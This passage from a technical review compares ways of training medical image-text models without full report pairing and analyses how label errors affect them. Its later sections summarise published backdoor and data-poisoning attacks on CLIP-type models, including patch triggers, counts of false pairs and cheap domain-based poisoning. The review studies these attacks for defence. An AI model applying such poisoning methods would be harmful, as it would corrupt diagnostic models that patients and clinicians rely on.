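Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues measured the value of the descriptions by training a second version of the model on category names alone. The two versions differed only modestly on diseases that both had seen in training. When tested with category names, the version trained with descriptions was more accurate at grading diabetic retinopathy (60.2% against 54.5%) but slightly worse at telling several common eye diseases apart (71.9% against 73.2%).

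The gap was much wider for diseases that the researchers had removed from the training data and then described in words:

| Test on unseen diseases | Images | Category names only (%) | With expert descriptions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, retinitis pigmentosa or macular hole | 60 | 65.0 | 98.3 |
| Normal, cataract or severe short-sightedness | 600 | 47.0 | 66.7 |

The 98.3% comes from only 60 images, so the second row, which uses 600, is more reliable. BiomedCLIP, a general medical model trained on 15 million image-text pairs from scientific articles, reached 72.7% on those 600 images when given only the disease names. However, its training data may have included these diseases, while FLAIR's did not.

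### Captions written by a language model

Writing expert descriptions for every disease and every kind of scan would take a long time. In *UniMed-CLIP*, Khattak, Kunhimon and colleagues (2024) instead used GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, to write captions. They gave it the disease or category name, the type of scan and, where available, the organ, but not the images, and asked for several captions in different styles. Images with the same label, scan type and organ share one set of captions, and each time an image is used in training, it is paired with a random caption from its set. They used the standard CLIP loss.

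Khattak and colleagues combined labelled images with existing image-text pairs into a dataset of 5.3 million examples, covering X-ray, CT, MRI, ultrasound, retinal photographs and microscope images of tissue. CT, MRI and ultrasound make up about a fifth of the dataset, and their main source is a collection with labels but no text.

The variety of captions mattered a great deal. Khattak and colleagues trained the model with one, five or ten captions per label and tested it on six datasets, one for each type of image:

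| Captions per label | Chest X-ray (%) | Knee MRI (%) | Retina (%) | Average of all six (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.9 | 86.6 | 36.9 | 52.7 |
| 5 | 62.0 | 89.3 | 52.1 | 56.2 |
| 10 | 65.9 | 85.3 | 67.4 | 62.3 |

The extra captions contain no new information about any image, so the gain must come from the wording. If each label has only one caption, the text encoder can memorise it and may then do badly when the test uses different sentences. Results on knee MRI hardly changed, however.

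UniMed-CLIP's zero-shot average across 21 datasets was 12.6 percentage points higher than BiomedCLIP's, and it used a third as much training data. The labels may explain part of the lead, as with MedCLIP. When Khattak and colleagues removed the specialised datasets for one type of image, performance on that type fell, most sharply for X-rays and retinal photographs.

Mistakes can enter UniMed-CLIP's training data through the labels or the captions. If an image's label is wrong, all of its captions are unsuitable, however well GPT-4o wrote them. A wrong caption can be paired with any image that shares the caption set, though with ten captions in the set, training would use it only about a tenth of the time.

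### Captions borrowed from similar photographs

*OralGPT* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2025), released in October 2025, reuses captions that experts wrote for other patients instead of writing captions from labels. The model diagnoses and describes four diseases of the lining of the mouth. It is a generative model that answers questions about a photograph in words, so its training does not use the contrastive losses described so far. But it had the same shortage of text: senior doctors had described 480 photographs, of which 335 were available for training, while another 659 had only a disease label.

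To find text for a photograph without a caption, the program takes these steps:

1. It computes embeddings of all the photographs with CLIP's image encoder.
2. It finds the captioned photographs whose embeddings have the highest cosine similarity to the new one.
3. It collects their captions and removes near-duplicates, stock phrases and captions with fewer than three medical terms.
4. It uses what remains as the new photograph's description in training.

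The published rule does not require the two photographs to show the same disease, although both have disease labels. This omission is strange because Zhang and colleagues chose four diseases that look alike, and CLIP may rate two photographs as similar because of the lighting or camera angle. The experts' captions usually name the disease and then describe the lesion's location and appearance. A borrowed caption can therefore give the wrong diagnosis, or name the right disease but put the lesion on the wrong side of the tongue. The filter in the third step checks how the captions are written, so it would catch neither error.

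Even so, the borrowed captions helped on average. Zhang and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, another language model, to score OralGPT's descriptions of 145 test photographs. Adding the borrowed captions raised the average score from 5.72 to 6.36, and the part for clinical correctness from 5.02 to 5.67. Measures of word overlap with the experts' descriptions also rose, but by less. These averages don't show how many of the borrowed captions were wrong, or whether limiting the search to the same disease would have worked better.

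### Evidence phrases and prototypes in LGDEA

LGDEA (LLM-Guided Diagnostic Evidence Alignment) also relies on similarity, but it compares reports as well as images and starts from a small number of true pairs. *LLM-Guided Diagnostic Evidence Alignment for Medical Vision–Language Pretraining under Limited Pairing* (Yan, Bai and colleagues, February 2026) presents the method for hospitals or research groups that have many X-rays and reports but know only a few of the matches between them.

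A language model reads each report and extracts evidence phrases, short descriptions of abnormal findings such as "patchy opacities". Yan and colleagues mainly used Spark, a Chinese commercial model. A text encoder then turns each phrase into an embedding z. Unlike MedCLIP's 14 labels, the phrases can keep details such as the location and texture of an opacity.

LGDEA then relates the phrases to 64 prototypes, which are learned embeddings that each stand for a kind of finding. Nobody names the prototypes in advance. The share of a phrase that belongs to prototype k, with embedding μ_k, is

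$$p(k\mid z) = \frac{\exp(z\cdot\mu_k/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{64}\exp(z\cdot\mu_j/\tau)}$$

Training adjusts the prototypes and the text encoder so that a mixture of prototypes, weighted by these shares, comes close to the original phrase embedding. Different phrases for the same finding should then have similar shares. This step needs no images, so it can use every report.

LGDEA processes images in a similar way, using 64 "lesion queries", small learned components that each gather information from the parts of the X-ray most relevant to them. The model compares the result of each query with the same prototypes and averages the shares over the whole image. If the image has a known report, training pushes the image's average shares towards those of the report's phrases. If it has none, training pushes lesions that look alike towards similar shares, so that the model can apply what it learns from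 images with reports to those without.

### Spreading the known pairs

After these steps, each image and each report has an embedding that summarises its evidence, and LGDEA uses these embeddings to infer new matches. It builds one similarity graph, S_I, for the images in a batch and another, S_T, for the reports. Each graph is a table of how similar every item is to every other, scaled so that each row adds up to 1. A third table, Y, has a row for each image and a column for each report, with a 1 for every known pair and a 0 everywhere else.

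The matching table P starts out equal to Y. LGDEA then applies the following rule twice:

$$P^{(t+1)} = S_I\,P^{(t)}\,S_T + Y$$

The product gives an image and a report a high value if the image resembles a second image, the report resembles a second report, and the second image and second report already match. Adding Y at each step keeps the values for known pairs high. Finally, LGDEA divides each row by its total and uses the results as soft targets, just as MedCLIP uses the targets it computes from labels.

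For a small example, take two similar images and two similar reports, with all graph weights equal to 0.5. The only known pair is image 1 with report 1:

$$Y=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad S_I=S_T=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.5\\0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

Two steps of the rule give

$$P^{(1)}=\begin{pmatrix}1.25&0.25\\0.25&0.25\end{pmatrix},\qquad P^{(2)}=\begin{pmatrix}1.5&0.5\\0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

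and dividing each row by its total gives

$$P=\begin{pmatrix}0.75&0.25\\0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

Image 2, which had no report, now matches report 1 with a weight of 0.5. By this author's own calculation, a false known pair would spread the same way, so image 2 would match the wrong report with a weight of 0.5.

Image 2 also matches report 2 with a weight of 0.5, so the rule does not distinguish between the two reports for this image. The graphs are informative only if some items are clearly more alike than others. But when known pairs are scarce, unequal weights can turn weak evidence into a high final weight. Suppose each item in the example gives 0.9 of its graph weight to itself and only 0.1 to the other. Image 2 now has little in common with image 1, yet its final weight for report 1 rises to 0.85. Before the division, image 2's row adds up to just 0.28, against 2.72 for image 1. The division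 scales both totals to 1, so the final weights no longer show that the evidence for image 2 was weak.

More known pairs in the batch would give image 2 better candidates. LGDEA used batches of 64 for most of its training. If 5% of the images in a collection had a known report, a representative batch would contain about three known pairs, which would have to supply matches for the other 60 or so images.

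### How well LGDEA worked

Yan and colleagues simulated a shortage of paired data with MIMIC-CXR by keeping 5% or 10% of the image-report pairs and treating all other images and reports as unpaired. This is easier than the situation in many hospitals, because the report for each separated image is probably still in the pool. In a harder version, the unpaired images came from CheXpert and the reports still came from MIMIC-CXR.

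The comparison models had used all the pairs. The strongest was usually MedAligner, an earlier model from some of the same researchers that matches words with image regions. In the table, "locating findings" is a contrast score averaged over eight findings. The score is higher if the model responds more strongly inside the area a radiologist marked than outside it.

| Model | Pairs used | Locating findings | Top sentence correct (%) | MIMIC-5x200 accuracy (%) |
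|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedCLIP | all | 0.53 | 44.4 | 52.5 |
| MedAligner | all | 0.79 | 55.9 | 77.9 |
| LGDEA | 5% | 0.85 | 53.3 | 79.4 |
| LGDEA | 10% | 0.91 | 56.3 | 80.0 |
| LGDEA with CheXpert images | 10% | 0.84 | 53.6 | 76.8 |

LGDEA's clearest gain was in locating findings. With 10% of the pairs, it beat every comparison model on all eight findings. Yan and colleagues also retrained three of the other models on half of the pairs, and LGDEA beat all three on every finding with only 5% of the pairs.

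The results with CheXpert images are weaker than Yan and colleagues describe. They write that this version also led on all eight findings, but their own figures put it behind MedAligner on three. Two of those differences are tiny, but for pleural effusion it scored 0.75 against MedAligner's 1.02. It also scored lower on every finding than the version trained only on MIMIC-CXR. Inferring matches seems to be harder when the images and reports come from different hospitals, a situation where developers would have a strong reason to use the method.

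LGDEA and MedAligner scored almost the same on text retrieval. As in Wang and colleagues' own evaluation, the test checked only whether the retrieved text matched the right disease, not whether it was the patient's own report.

Yan and colleagues also report "zero-shot" classification accuracy on three further datasets, but the term does not apply because they trained a classifier on top of the image encoder with labelled examples. LGDEA led on two of the three datasets, reaching 90.5% on COVID-19 images, for example, against MedAligner's 88.2%. Its lead on COVID-19 images depends on the number of prototypes and queries. Accuracy was below 88.2% with all six of the other combinations they tried.

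Figures for MIMIC-5x200 do not carry over between papers either. GLoRIA scored 33.1% in Wang and colleagues' tests and 72.2% here.

To see which parts of LGDEA mattered, Yan and colleagues removed them one at a time from the 10% version:

| Part removed | Locating findings | Top sentence correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 | 56.3 |
| Learning prototypes from phrases | 0.72 | 51.6 |
| Comparing unpaired images by their lesions | 0.78 | 53.1 |
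| Comparing images with the phrases in their known reports | 0.80 | 54.1 |
| Inferring new matches with the propagation rule | 0.81 | 53.3 |

Removing the propagation rule hurt LGDEA's ability to locate findings, but less than removing other components did. Even without inferred matches, LGDEA's average was slightly above MedAligner's, so most of its advantage seems to come from breaking reports into phrases and organising them around prototypes. A developer worried that the rule might spread false matches could leave it out and keep much of the benefit, although LGDEA would then be about three points worse at retrieving text.

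The choice of language model made little difference to classification. With Qwen-7B or LLaMA-8B, two smaller open models, accuracy on MIMIC-5x200 stayed within 0.3 points of the result with Spark. Yan and colleagues conclude that LGDEA does not depend on a particular model, but the choice mattered more for locating findings. The score for pleural effusion fell from 1.09 with Spark to 0.80 with Qwen, and the score for pneumothorax fell from 0.85 with Spark to 0.69 with LLaMA.

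### What each method trusts

Every method replaces the missing report with a substitute that must be accurate. Some substitutes, such as diagnostic labels, are fairly dependable. Li, Lai and colleagues (2025) found in *More performant and scalable* that language models extract these labels from reports with a score above 96 out of 100, where guessing scores 50. A similarity score is harder to check, because two images can look alike for reasons unrelated to disease.

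| Method | Text that training uses for an image | What has to be right |
|---|---|---|
| MedCLIP | Any sentence, weighted by shared findings | A label extractor, for both images and text |
| CXR-CLIP | Template sentences for the image's own labels | The labels, which for CheXpert come from an extractor |
| FLAIR | Every text in the batch from the same category | Mostly human labels, and experts' descriptions of each disease |
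| UniMed-CLIP | One of several captions for the image's label | Human or extracted labels, and a language model's wording |
| OralGPT | Expert captions of similar photographs | A similarity score from CLIP |
| LGDEA | Known reports, and reports inferred from them | The known pairs, a language model's choice of phrases, and similarity scores |

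## GreenRFM: how often disease labels are wrong and what the errors do

Most substitutes for a missing report depend on disease labels, so the error rate of those labels matters. GreenRFM, a model for CT and MRI scans that Li and colleagues released in March 2026 and revised in June, offers unusually detailed evidence. It doesn't need weak pairing, because every scan in its data has its own report, but it still trains on labels that a language model extracts from those reports. Li and colleagues checked a sample of the labels against the report text, and also corrupted labels on purpose to measure how much the model's performance dropped. In the sample, outright false positives were rare and missed findings were more common. The drop in performance depended heavily on the kind of error.

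### How GreenRFM uses labels

The language model, Doubao from the Chinese company ByteDance, marks each finding on a fixed list as present, absent or uncertain. The list has 18 findings for chest CT and 30 for abdominal CT. "Uncertain" also covers findings that the report doesn't mention. A program rejects answers in the wrong format, such as a "2" for nodules in both lungs, but it cannot detect false labels that are formatted correctly.

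Training has two stages. First, the image encoder and the text encoder separately learn to predict the labels. Then the contrastive loss trains them to match each scan with its own report while both continue to predict labels. The label-prediction losses exclude uncertain labels.

Li and colleagues measure the result with AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen scan with a finding higher than a randomly chosen scan without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. On CT-RATE, training only to match scans with reports gave an AUC of 0.806, and adding the labels raised it to 0.848. Most of the gain came from training the image encoder on the labels.

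### An audit of 565 labels

The audit used reports from Merlin, a collection of abdominal CT scans from Stanford. For each of the 30 findings, Li and colleagues picked up to 20 reports that mentioned it, with a quota for each of Doubao's three labels. A board-certified radiologist read the relevant sentences and gave a separate verdict.

| Radiologist's verdict | Doubao: present | Doubao: absent | Doubao: uncertain | Total |
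|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 233 | 25 | 82 | 340 |
| Absent | 3 | 132 | 36 | 171 |
| Uncertain | 4 | 11 | 39 | 54 |

Doubao's sensitivity, the share of present findings that it labelled present, was 0.903. Its specificity, the share of absent findings that it labelled absent, was 0.978. Both figures exclude cases that either Doubao or the radiologist called uncertain. If the 82 present findings that Doubao called uncertain count as misses, sensitivity falls to 0.685.

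Doubao and the radiologist disagreed on 161 samples, and Doubao had labeled 118 of them "uncertain". For example, when a report named a "renal cyst", the radiologist also counted it as a low-density area in the kidney, but Doubao labeled that finding "uncertain". GreenRFM skips uncertain labels, so these errors waste training data but don't teach the model anything false.

In another 15 samples, Doubao gave a definite label where the radiologist was uncertain. The remaining 28 were direct contradictions, with 25 missed findings and three hard false positives (findings labelled present that the radiologist judged absent). Li and colleagues give the false-positive rate as 0.53% of all 565 samples. Error rates for each type of label are more useful to a developer deciding how far to trust a label. The radiologist contradicted 3 of 240 "present" labels (about 1%) and 25 of 168 "absent" labels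 (15%). In a method like MedCLIP's, a false positive would add unsuitable matches, while a missed finding would remove good ones and could make a sick patient's image resemble a healthy patient's.

The audit is limited because the radiologist read the reports and not the scans. If a report missed a tumour, a label that repeats the mistake counts as correct.

Even so, the errors did not visibly harm training. Li and colleagues trained the same image encoder separately on Doubao's labels and on the labels supplied with Merlin, and it reached AUCs of 0.874 and 0.858, respectively.

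### Negation, doubt and older extractors

Wang and colleagues admitted faults in MedCLIP's extraction system, including missed negation. Doubao handled negation well, with two hard false positives among 289 audited samples that contained it. It did worse on expressions of doubt, where its labels matched the radiologist's in only 63.5% of 96 samples.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, a newer language model, did better. Li and colleagues repeated the extraction with it, then added six rules based on Doubao's mistakes, including one for conditions that have resolved and one that limits how far a "no" applies within a sentence.

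| Extractor | Agreement on all three labels (%) | F1, uncertain cases left out |
|---|---|---|
| Doubao | 71.5 | 0.943 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, same instructions | 78.0 | 0.982 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 with six added rules | 91.7 | 0.985 |

The newer model accounts for nearly all of the gain on definite labels. The rules mainly affected which cases it labeled "uncertain". Their benefit is probably somewhat overstated, because Li and colleagues tested the rules on the same 565 samples they had used to derive them. GreenRFM's main results still use Doubao's original labels.

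Older extractors, including the one behind CheXpert's labels, search for listed phrases and apply hand-written rules to the words around them. Errors in automatically extracted labels can be crude. *Boosting Medical Visual Understanding from Multi-Granular Language Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) prints examples of the MIMIC-CXR labels and reports used to train its model, MGLL. One example has the label "Pleural Effusion" beside a report that reads "There is no pneumothorax or pleural effusion." Another has "No Finding" beside a report of an enlarged heart and a small effusion. The errors could come from the extractor or from later processing, such as treating any mention of a disease as a positive label. A few examples cannot give an error rate, but label matching would spread errors of this kind to other patients' images.

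The trained models themselves have trouble with negation, as Ko and Park had already found, and better extraction would not fix that. Abbasi, Taghipour and Beheshti (2026), in *NAST*, wrote pairs of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays from 6,965 studies. The two questions in a pair had the same meaning, but one used a negated phrase such as "No pneumonia is seen" and the other a positive one such as "Aerated alveoli are seen" (alveoli are the lungs' air sacs). All seven medical models they tested, including MedCLIP and UniMed-CLIP, were less accurate with the negated wording. Abbasi and colleagues took the presence or absence of each disease from existing labels and had two radiologists review the questions, so the gap reflects how the models handle text, not how an extractor does.

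### When two hospitals would label a scan differently

A label can match its report and still be wrong by another hospital's standards. Li and colleagues took 554 CT-RATE cases labelled positive for hiatal hernia, in which part of the stomach pushes up through the diaphragm. Radiologists in China reread the images and said they would report a hernia in 188 of the cases (33.9%) under local practice.

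Some of the other 366 labels may be mistakes, since the reread did not separate errors from differences in reporting custom. But a difference in custom is plausible, because a small hernia may cause no symptoms and a radiologist can reasonably leave it out. Labels taken from chest CT reports at one hospital in Anhui province were positive for hiatal hernia in 103 of 29,377 scans (0.35%), compared with 417 of 3,039 images (about 14%) in CT-RATE's validation set. Even a third of 14% is far above 0.35%, so probably either the two hospitals also differ in their patients or the Anhui reports omit many hernias that the radiologists would accept if asked.

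Retraining at the Anhui hospital also suggests that what the hospital counts as a finding affects performance more than its equipment does. A GreenRFM model trained on Stanford's abdominal scans had an AUC of 0.705 there. Adjusting only a few internal values to allow for scanner differences raised it to 0.714. Keeping the image encoder fixed and training a new classifier on local labels raised it to 0.768. Li and colleagues caution that the comparison was not designed to isolate single causes.

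This is a problem for weak pairing, which often takes images from one hospital and text from another. MedCLIP treats "edema" at Stanford and "edema" in Boston as the same finding. If the two hospitals use different criteria for edema, some of MedCLIP's matches are wrong even though both labels are accurate, and checking labels against reports would not find these errors.

### Corrupting the labels on purpose

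For the stress test, Li and colleagues trained models on altered Merlin labels and tested them against clean ones. In some runs, they reassigned uncertain labels to "present", "absent" or a random choice between the two. In others, they flipped a random share of the definite labels. The table gives the AUC of the image encoder after the first stage and of zero-shot classification after the second stage, which matches scans with reports.

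| Change to the training labels | First stage | Zero-shot |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.856 | 0.835 |
| Every uncertain label becomes "absent" | 0.828 | 0.825 |
| Every uncertain label becomes "present" | 0.785 | 0.797 |
| Every uncertain label becomes one or the other at random | 0.770 | 0.799 |
| 20% of definite labels flipped | 0.795 | 0.810 |
| 40% of definite labels flipped | 0.529 | 0.775 |
| 100% of definite labels flipped | 0.135 | 0.826 |

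Treating uncertain findings as absent did the least harm, probably because radiologists leave many absent findings out of their reports. Li and colleagues conclude that the model tolerates realistic confusion about uncertain findings better than arbitrary flips. The 40% flips support this conclusion, since they brought the first stage close to guessing. But the 20% flips, which Li and colleagues omit from their written discussion of the results, did slightly less damage than turning every uncertain label into "present" or a random answer.

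In the audit, Doubao contradicted the radiologist in about 7% of the cases where both gave a definite answer. The lowest error rate in the stress test was 20%, so GreenRFM's real label errors are milder than any in the table if they behave like random flips.

The AUC of 0.135 in the last row means that the encoder usually ranks scans without a finding above scans with it. With every label reversed, the encoder learned to recognise the findings about as well as before but gave the opposite answers. The second stage then matched scans with their true reports, which connected the images to the right words again. Something similar probably explains why zero-shot AUC stayed at 0.775 with 40% of labels flipped. MedCLIP lacks the protection that true pairs give GreenRFM.

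The test of MGLL supports GreenRFM's policy of skipping doubtful labels. Li, Wang and colleagues damaged 20% of the text that came with a set of X-rays, either deleting parts of it or making parts wrong. They then froze the image encoder and trained a simple classifier on top. The AUC fell from 0.839 to 0.811 with missing text and to 0.800 with wrong text. This is only indirect evidence about disease labels, because the text described the type of examination and the view, such as "Chest X-ray" or "Lateral View".

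### Why random errors partly cancel

Write a finding's true label as y, with +1 for present and −1 for absent. If a random share p of the labels is flipped, the average recorded label is

$$(1-p)\,y + p\,(-y) = (1-2p)\,y$$

With 20% of labels flipped, the average keeps 60% of its strength, and with 40% flipped it keeps 20%. It still points in the right direction as long as fewer than half the labels are flipped, so a network with enough data could learn the finding despite the errors.

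The amount of data needed depends on how common the finding is. Suppose 50 of 1,000 scans show a finding and 40% of labels flip. Then 30 of the true cases are still labelled "present", but so are 380 scans without the finding. About 7% of the scans labelled "present" have the finding, compared with 3% of those labelled "absent". The two groups still differ, but only slightly, which may be why GreenRFM's first stage learned almost nothing at a 40% error rate.

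Random label errors do less harm when they are spread across many classes. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (Ma, Hou and colleagues, 2025) tested this with microscope images of bowel tissue in nine classes. When half of the labels in a class are wrong at random, the right label still accounts for 50% and each of the eight wrong labels for about 6%. Ordinary training on such labels reached 93.8% accuracy at its best point, slightly below the 94.4% it reached with 20% of labels wrong.

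Ma and colleagues then made the errors depend on the image. They trained a separate network on correct labels and drew each wrong label from the classes with the highest scores from this network, so that the errors confused images that look alike. With half of the labels wrong in this way, the best accuracy was 76.6%. These errors are uneven, and for some kinds of image a single wrong label can be as common as the right one.

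Both figures come from the point in training when accuracy was highest. Networks tend to learn the general pattern first and memorise individual wrong labels later. By the last five passes over the data, accuracy had fallen to 52.3% with random errors and 56.5% with image-dependent ones. Stopping early avoids most of that loss, even if the images used to choose the stopping point also have wrong labels. It gave 93.0% accuracy with random errors and 76.3% with image-dependent ones.

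Real errors are even harder to correct. On CheXpert's extracted labels, only two of the ten existing methods for handling wrong labels did better than ordinary training by the end of training, and both did only slightly better. Some of the others discard examples that are difficult for the network to learn, which tends to remove cases of rare diseases along with the mislabeled examples.

### Errors tied to a visible mark

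Label errors do the most harm when they correlate with something the network can detect in the image. Suppose 1,000 X-rays show fluid around the lungs, 100 of them have a small metal marker in one corner, and 10% of all the labels wrongly say that there is no fluid. If the errors are random, about 90 of the 100 X-rays with the marker still have the right label, and the marker doesn't help predict the label. If all 100 errors fall on the X-rays with the marker, the network can reduce its loss by learning that the marker means "no fluid", and more data with the same pattern of errors would strengthen that association.

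The overall error rate is 10% in both cases. The second model may even be more accurate on ordinary X-rays without the marker, since all of its training labels for those images were correct. It then behaves like a backdoored model, whether or not anyone intended it. A deliberate attack such as BadMatch creates the same link by giving false labels to images with a trigger.

Jin, Huang and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Backdoor Attack on Unpaired Medical Image-Text Foundation Models* that this has already happened by accident. They show chest X-rays and pictures from inside the digestive tract with patches that resemble artificial triggers, and they note that medical labels are often wrong. From this they infer that many medical datasets are "intrinsically 'poisoned'".

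The inference also requires that the labels be wrong more often, and in a consistent direction, on images with the marks. If the marks and the errors are both common but unrelated, the errors partly cancel, as they would on any other image. Jin and colleagues give example pictures and a general reference to noisy labels, but neither shows that the marks and errors are linked.

Chest drains illustrate the difference. A drain is a tube that lets air or fluid out of the chest, and doctors often insert one to treat a pneumothorax. The tube is easy to see on an X-ray and often appears with the label "pneumothorax", so a model may learn to detect the tube instead of the air. This shortcut is dangerous because the patients who most need a diagnosis have not yet had a drain inserted. But the labels can all be correct, so the shortcut isn't poisoning as Jin and colleagues use the term.

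Suppose 1,000 X-rays show a drain, and the lung has fully re-expanded in 400 of them. With correct labels, the model can learn from those 400 images that a drain alone does not mean pneumothorax. But suppose the label extractor misreads reports such as "chest tube in place, pneumothorax resolved" and labels 300 of the 400 as positive. Then 900 of the 1,000 images are labeled positive, and most of the evidence against treating the drain as a sign of pneumothorax is gone. The drain now predicts wrong labels, which makes it close to an accidental trigger.

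This kind of error is realistic. Li and colleagues listed descriptions of surgery and earlier disease among the wordings most likely to mislead an extractor, and two of their six added rules deal with post-operative and resolved conditions. Patients with such reports are also more likely to have tubes, clips or scars visible on the image. An audit that compares labels only with text could find the misread sentences but not their connection to a visible object. To find that connection, an auditor would have to check the images and compare the error rate with and without the drain among patients whose lungs are in the same condition.

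## What one false record does under strict pairing and under label matching

In their study of backdoors in MedCLIP, Jin and colleagues argue that label matching makes a false label more harmful because it pairs a mislabelled image with many unsuitable texts, while strict pairing would pair it with only one. But a false record also does a lot of damage under strict pairing, so judging their claim requires comparing the two.

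### A backdoor from 300 false pairs

Carlini and Terzis (2021) carried out the first attacks on a CLIP-type model in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*. They trained CLIP models from scratch on Conceptual Captions, a set of 3 million captioned web images, after adding a small number of false pairs. They assumed an attacker who can add records to the training data but cannot influence the training itself or how anyone later uses the model.

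For the backdoor, they pasted a checkerboard patch into the upper left corner of various images, covering less than 1% of each. They gave each image a caption from the training data that contained the name of the target class. If the target was "basketball", for example, the caption could describe a basketball player attempting a dunk. With 300 such pairs, or 0.01% of the training data, the attack succeeded 50% of the time in zero-shot classification, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among the 1,000 classes. Accuracy on ordinary images did not fall by a statistically significant amount.

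The patch worked by dominating the embedding. Two unrelated images normally had a cosine similarity of about 0.1, but adding the patch to both raised it to 0.78.

Making the model misclassify one particular image without a trigger took even fewer records. Carlini and Terzis added the same image three times with three different captions, and 40% of the models they trained put it in the chosen class. In a second collection of 15 million pairs, 15 false records succeeded 20% of the time.

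The captions had to differ from one another because training can reduce the loss on a false pair by moving either the image's embedding towards the text's, which is what the attacker wants, or the text's embedding towards the image's. If many different captions accompany the patch, moving the image's embedding is easier than moving every caption's. An attacker may also want to corrupt the text encoder, and *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Multimodal Encoders* (2022) found that both encoders are vulnerable, though in different ways.

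Carlini and Terzis also varied the size of the training set. With 300 false pairs, the attack was about as strong in a set of 3 million as in one of 50,000. With 75 false pairs, it stayed strong until the set reached about a million. They measured strength by how similar the patch made the embeddings of different images, because measuring the success rate would have taken too much computing. On this measure, the number of false pairs matters more than their share, at least up to a point.

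This makes percentages from different studies hard to compare. Carlini and Terzis contrast their 0.01% with the 1% that earlier attacks on ordinary classifiers typically needed, but the numbers of images are much closer. Their 0.01% is 300 images, and 1% of a 50,000-image training set, a common size in such research, is 500. Medical collections are much smaller than web collections, so if 300 records were also enough to attack a model trained on MIMIC-CXR, an attacker would need 0.08% of its images.

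### Later attacks on strictly paired models

Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, repeated the patch attack with 0.01% of the data poisoned and had a 100% success rate. This was about 230 records, because they could download only 2.3 million of the original pairs. Their attack may have done better than Carlini and Terzis's because their false captions followed templates such as "a photo of a banana", which are similar to the wording used in zero-shot classification.

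Huang and colleagues also tried several less conspicuous triggers, including colour filters and slight distortions of the whole image, and these attacks needed more records. Each row in the table shows the lowest poisoning rate they settled on after a coarse search.

| Trigger | Share of data poisoned (%) | Success with ResNet-50 (%) | Success with a vision transformer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 0.01 (ResNet-50), 0.1 (transformer) | 100.0 | 99.8 |
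| Patch, with true captions | 0.07 | 95.0 | 19.0 |
| Colour filter | 0.1 | 78.7 | 41.4 |
| Slight warping of the image | 0.1 | 83.8 | 12.2 |
| Faint overlay of another picture | 0.1 | 75.9 | 95.8 |

The often-repeated figure of 0.01% therefore applies to a patch trigger on one type of encoder and is a poor guide to how many records an attacker would need for a faint trigger in a chest X-ray.

Small training sets are also vulnerable. The attack in *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment* (2025) succeeded 93.1% of the time against a CLIP model trained from scratch on 50,000 pairs. Hospitals have an interest in federated learning, in which several institutions train a shared model without pooling their data. A review, *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (2026), describes further attacks on this kind of training.

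Strict pairing can probably also produce a backdoor by accident. Huang and colleagues noticed 798 similar pictures of a birthday cake in Conceptual Captions, all with the same caption. They searched for a pattern that would make a trained model treat any image as this cake. The pattern they found worked on 92.4% of test images with their own model, and a similar search succeeded on 98.9% with a public model trained on a larger collection. These results are good evidence that the repeated pictures affected the models, but weaker evidence of a backdoor in the usual sense, because such a search can sometimes find a pattern that fools a clean model.

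Huang and colleagues cite research showing that an attacker could poison 0.01% of a large web collection by spending $10 on expired web domains. False records are harder to get into hospital archives, though perhaps not into a public repository of teaching cases.

### One wrong label in a batch of four

Under label matching, a false label changes the soft targets that MedCLIP computes from lists of findings. The figures below were calculated for this report from the formula Wang and colleagues published.

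Take a batch of four images and four texts. Two of the images and two of the texts have the label "pneumonia", and the others have "no finding". Texts with the same label as an image have a similarity of 1 with it, and the others have a similarity of 0. A pneumonia image therefore gives the two pneumonia texts a combined target of

$$\frac{2e}{2e+2} \approx 0.731$$

and the two normal texts get the remaining 0.269. If someone changes the image's label to "no finding", the two figures trade places.

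MedCLIP also trains in the opposite direction, splitting each text's target among the images. A pneumonia text used to have two matching images in the batch but now has one, and a normal text now has three.

| Target | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| From the image to the two pneumonia texts together | 0.731 | 0.269 |
| From the image to the two normal texts together | 0.269 | 0.731 |
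| From each pneumonia text to the image | 0.366 | 0.175 |
| From each normal text to the image | 0.134 | 0.297 |

The wrong label also changes the targets for correctly labelled images. For each pneumonia text, the target for the other pneumonia image rises from 0.366 to 0.475. For each normal text, the target for each of the two truly normal images falls from 0.366 to 0.297. Only the mislabelled image's four image-to-text targets change, out of 16, but all 16 text-to-image targets change because each text's targets must still add up to one.

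Jin and colleagues present this spread as the main difference from strict pairing. They say that shuffling image-text pairs affects only the diagonal of the prediction table, where the true pairs are, while a false label affects the whole table. But a false pair also has effects beyond the diagonal under strict pairing, because its text counts as a wrong answer for every other image in the batch. Training therefore pushes a false report of pneumonia away from any genuine pneumonia images in that batch.

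### How strong the push is

The strength of each push follows from the loss. For the image-to-text direction, the slope of image i's loss with respect to its similarity with text j is

$$\frac{\hat{y}_{ij}-y_{ij}}{\tau}$$

where ŷ is the model's predicted share, y is the target and τ is the temperature. Changing a target therefore changes the push in proportion.

Under strict pairing, a forged report receives a target of 1, the image's entire weight. A wrong label changes MedCLIP's flatter targets much less. In a batch of 100 texts, let ten fit the image's true disease, ten fit the false one and 80 fit neither. By the author's own calculation, the wrong label raises the combined target of the ten texts that fit the false disease from 0.085 to 0.232. The change is about 15% of the image's total weight, spread over ten texts.

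This does not make MedCLIP more resistant to false labels, since its flat targets weaken the correct labels in the same way. It also doesn't apply to every method that matches by label. FLAIR, the retinal model, divides the whole target among texts of the image's own category, so a wrong label would move all of the weight, as a forged report does under strict pairing.

### The number of false pairs and their share

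One mislabelled image in MedCLIP's training data can be paired with text from any of 201,063 reports, but correctly labelled images can be paired with the same texts. The following figures are again the author's own calculations.

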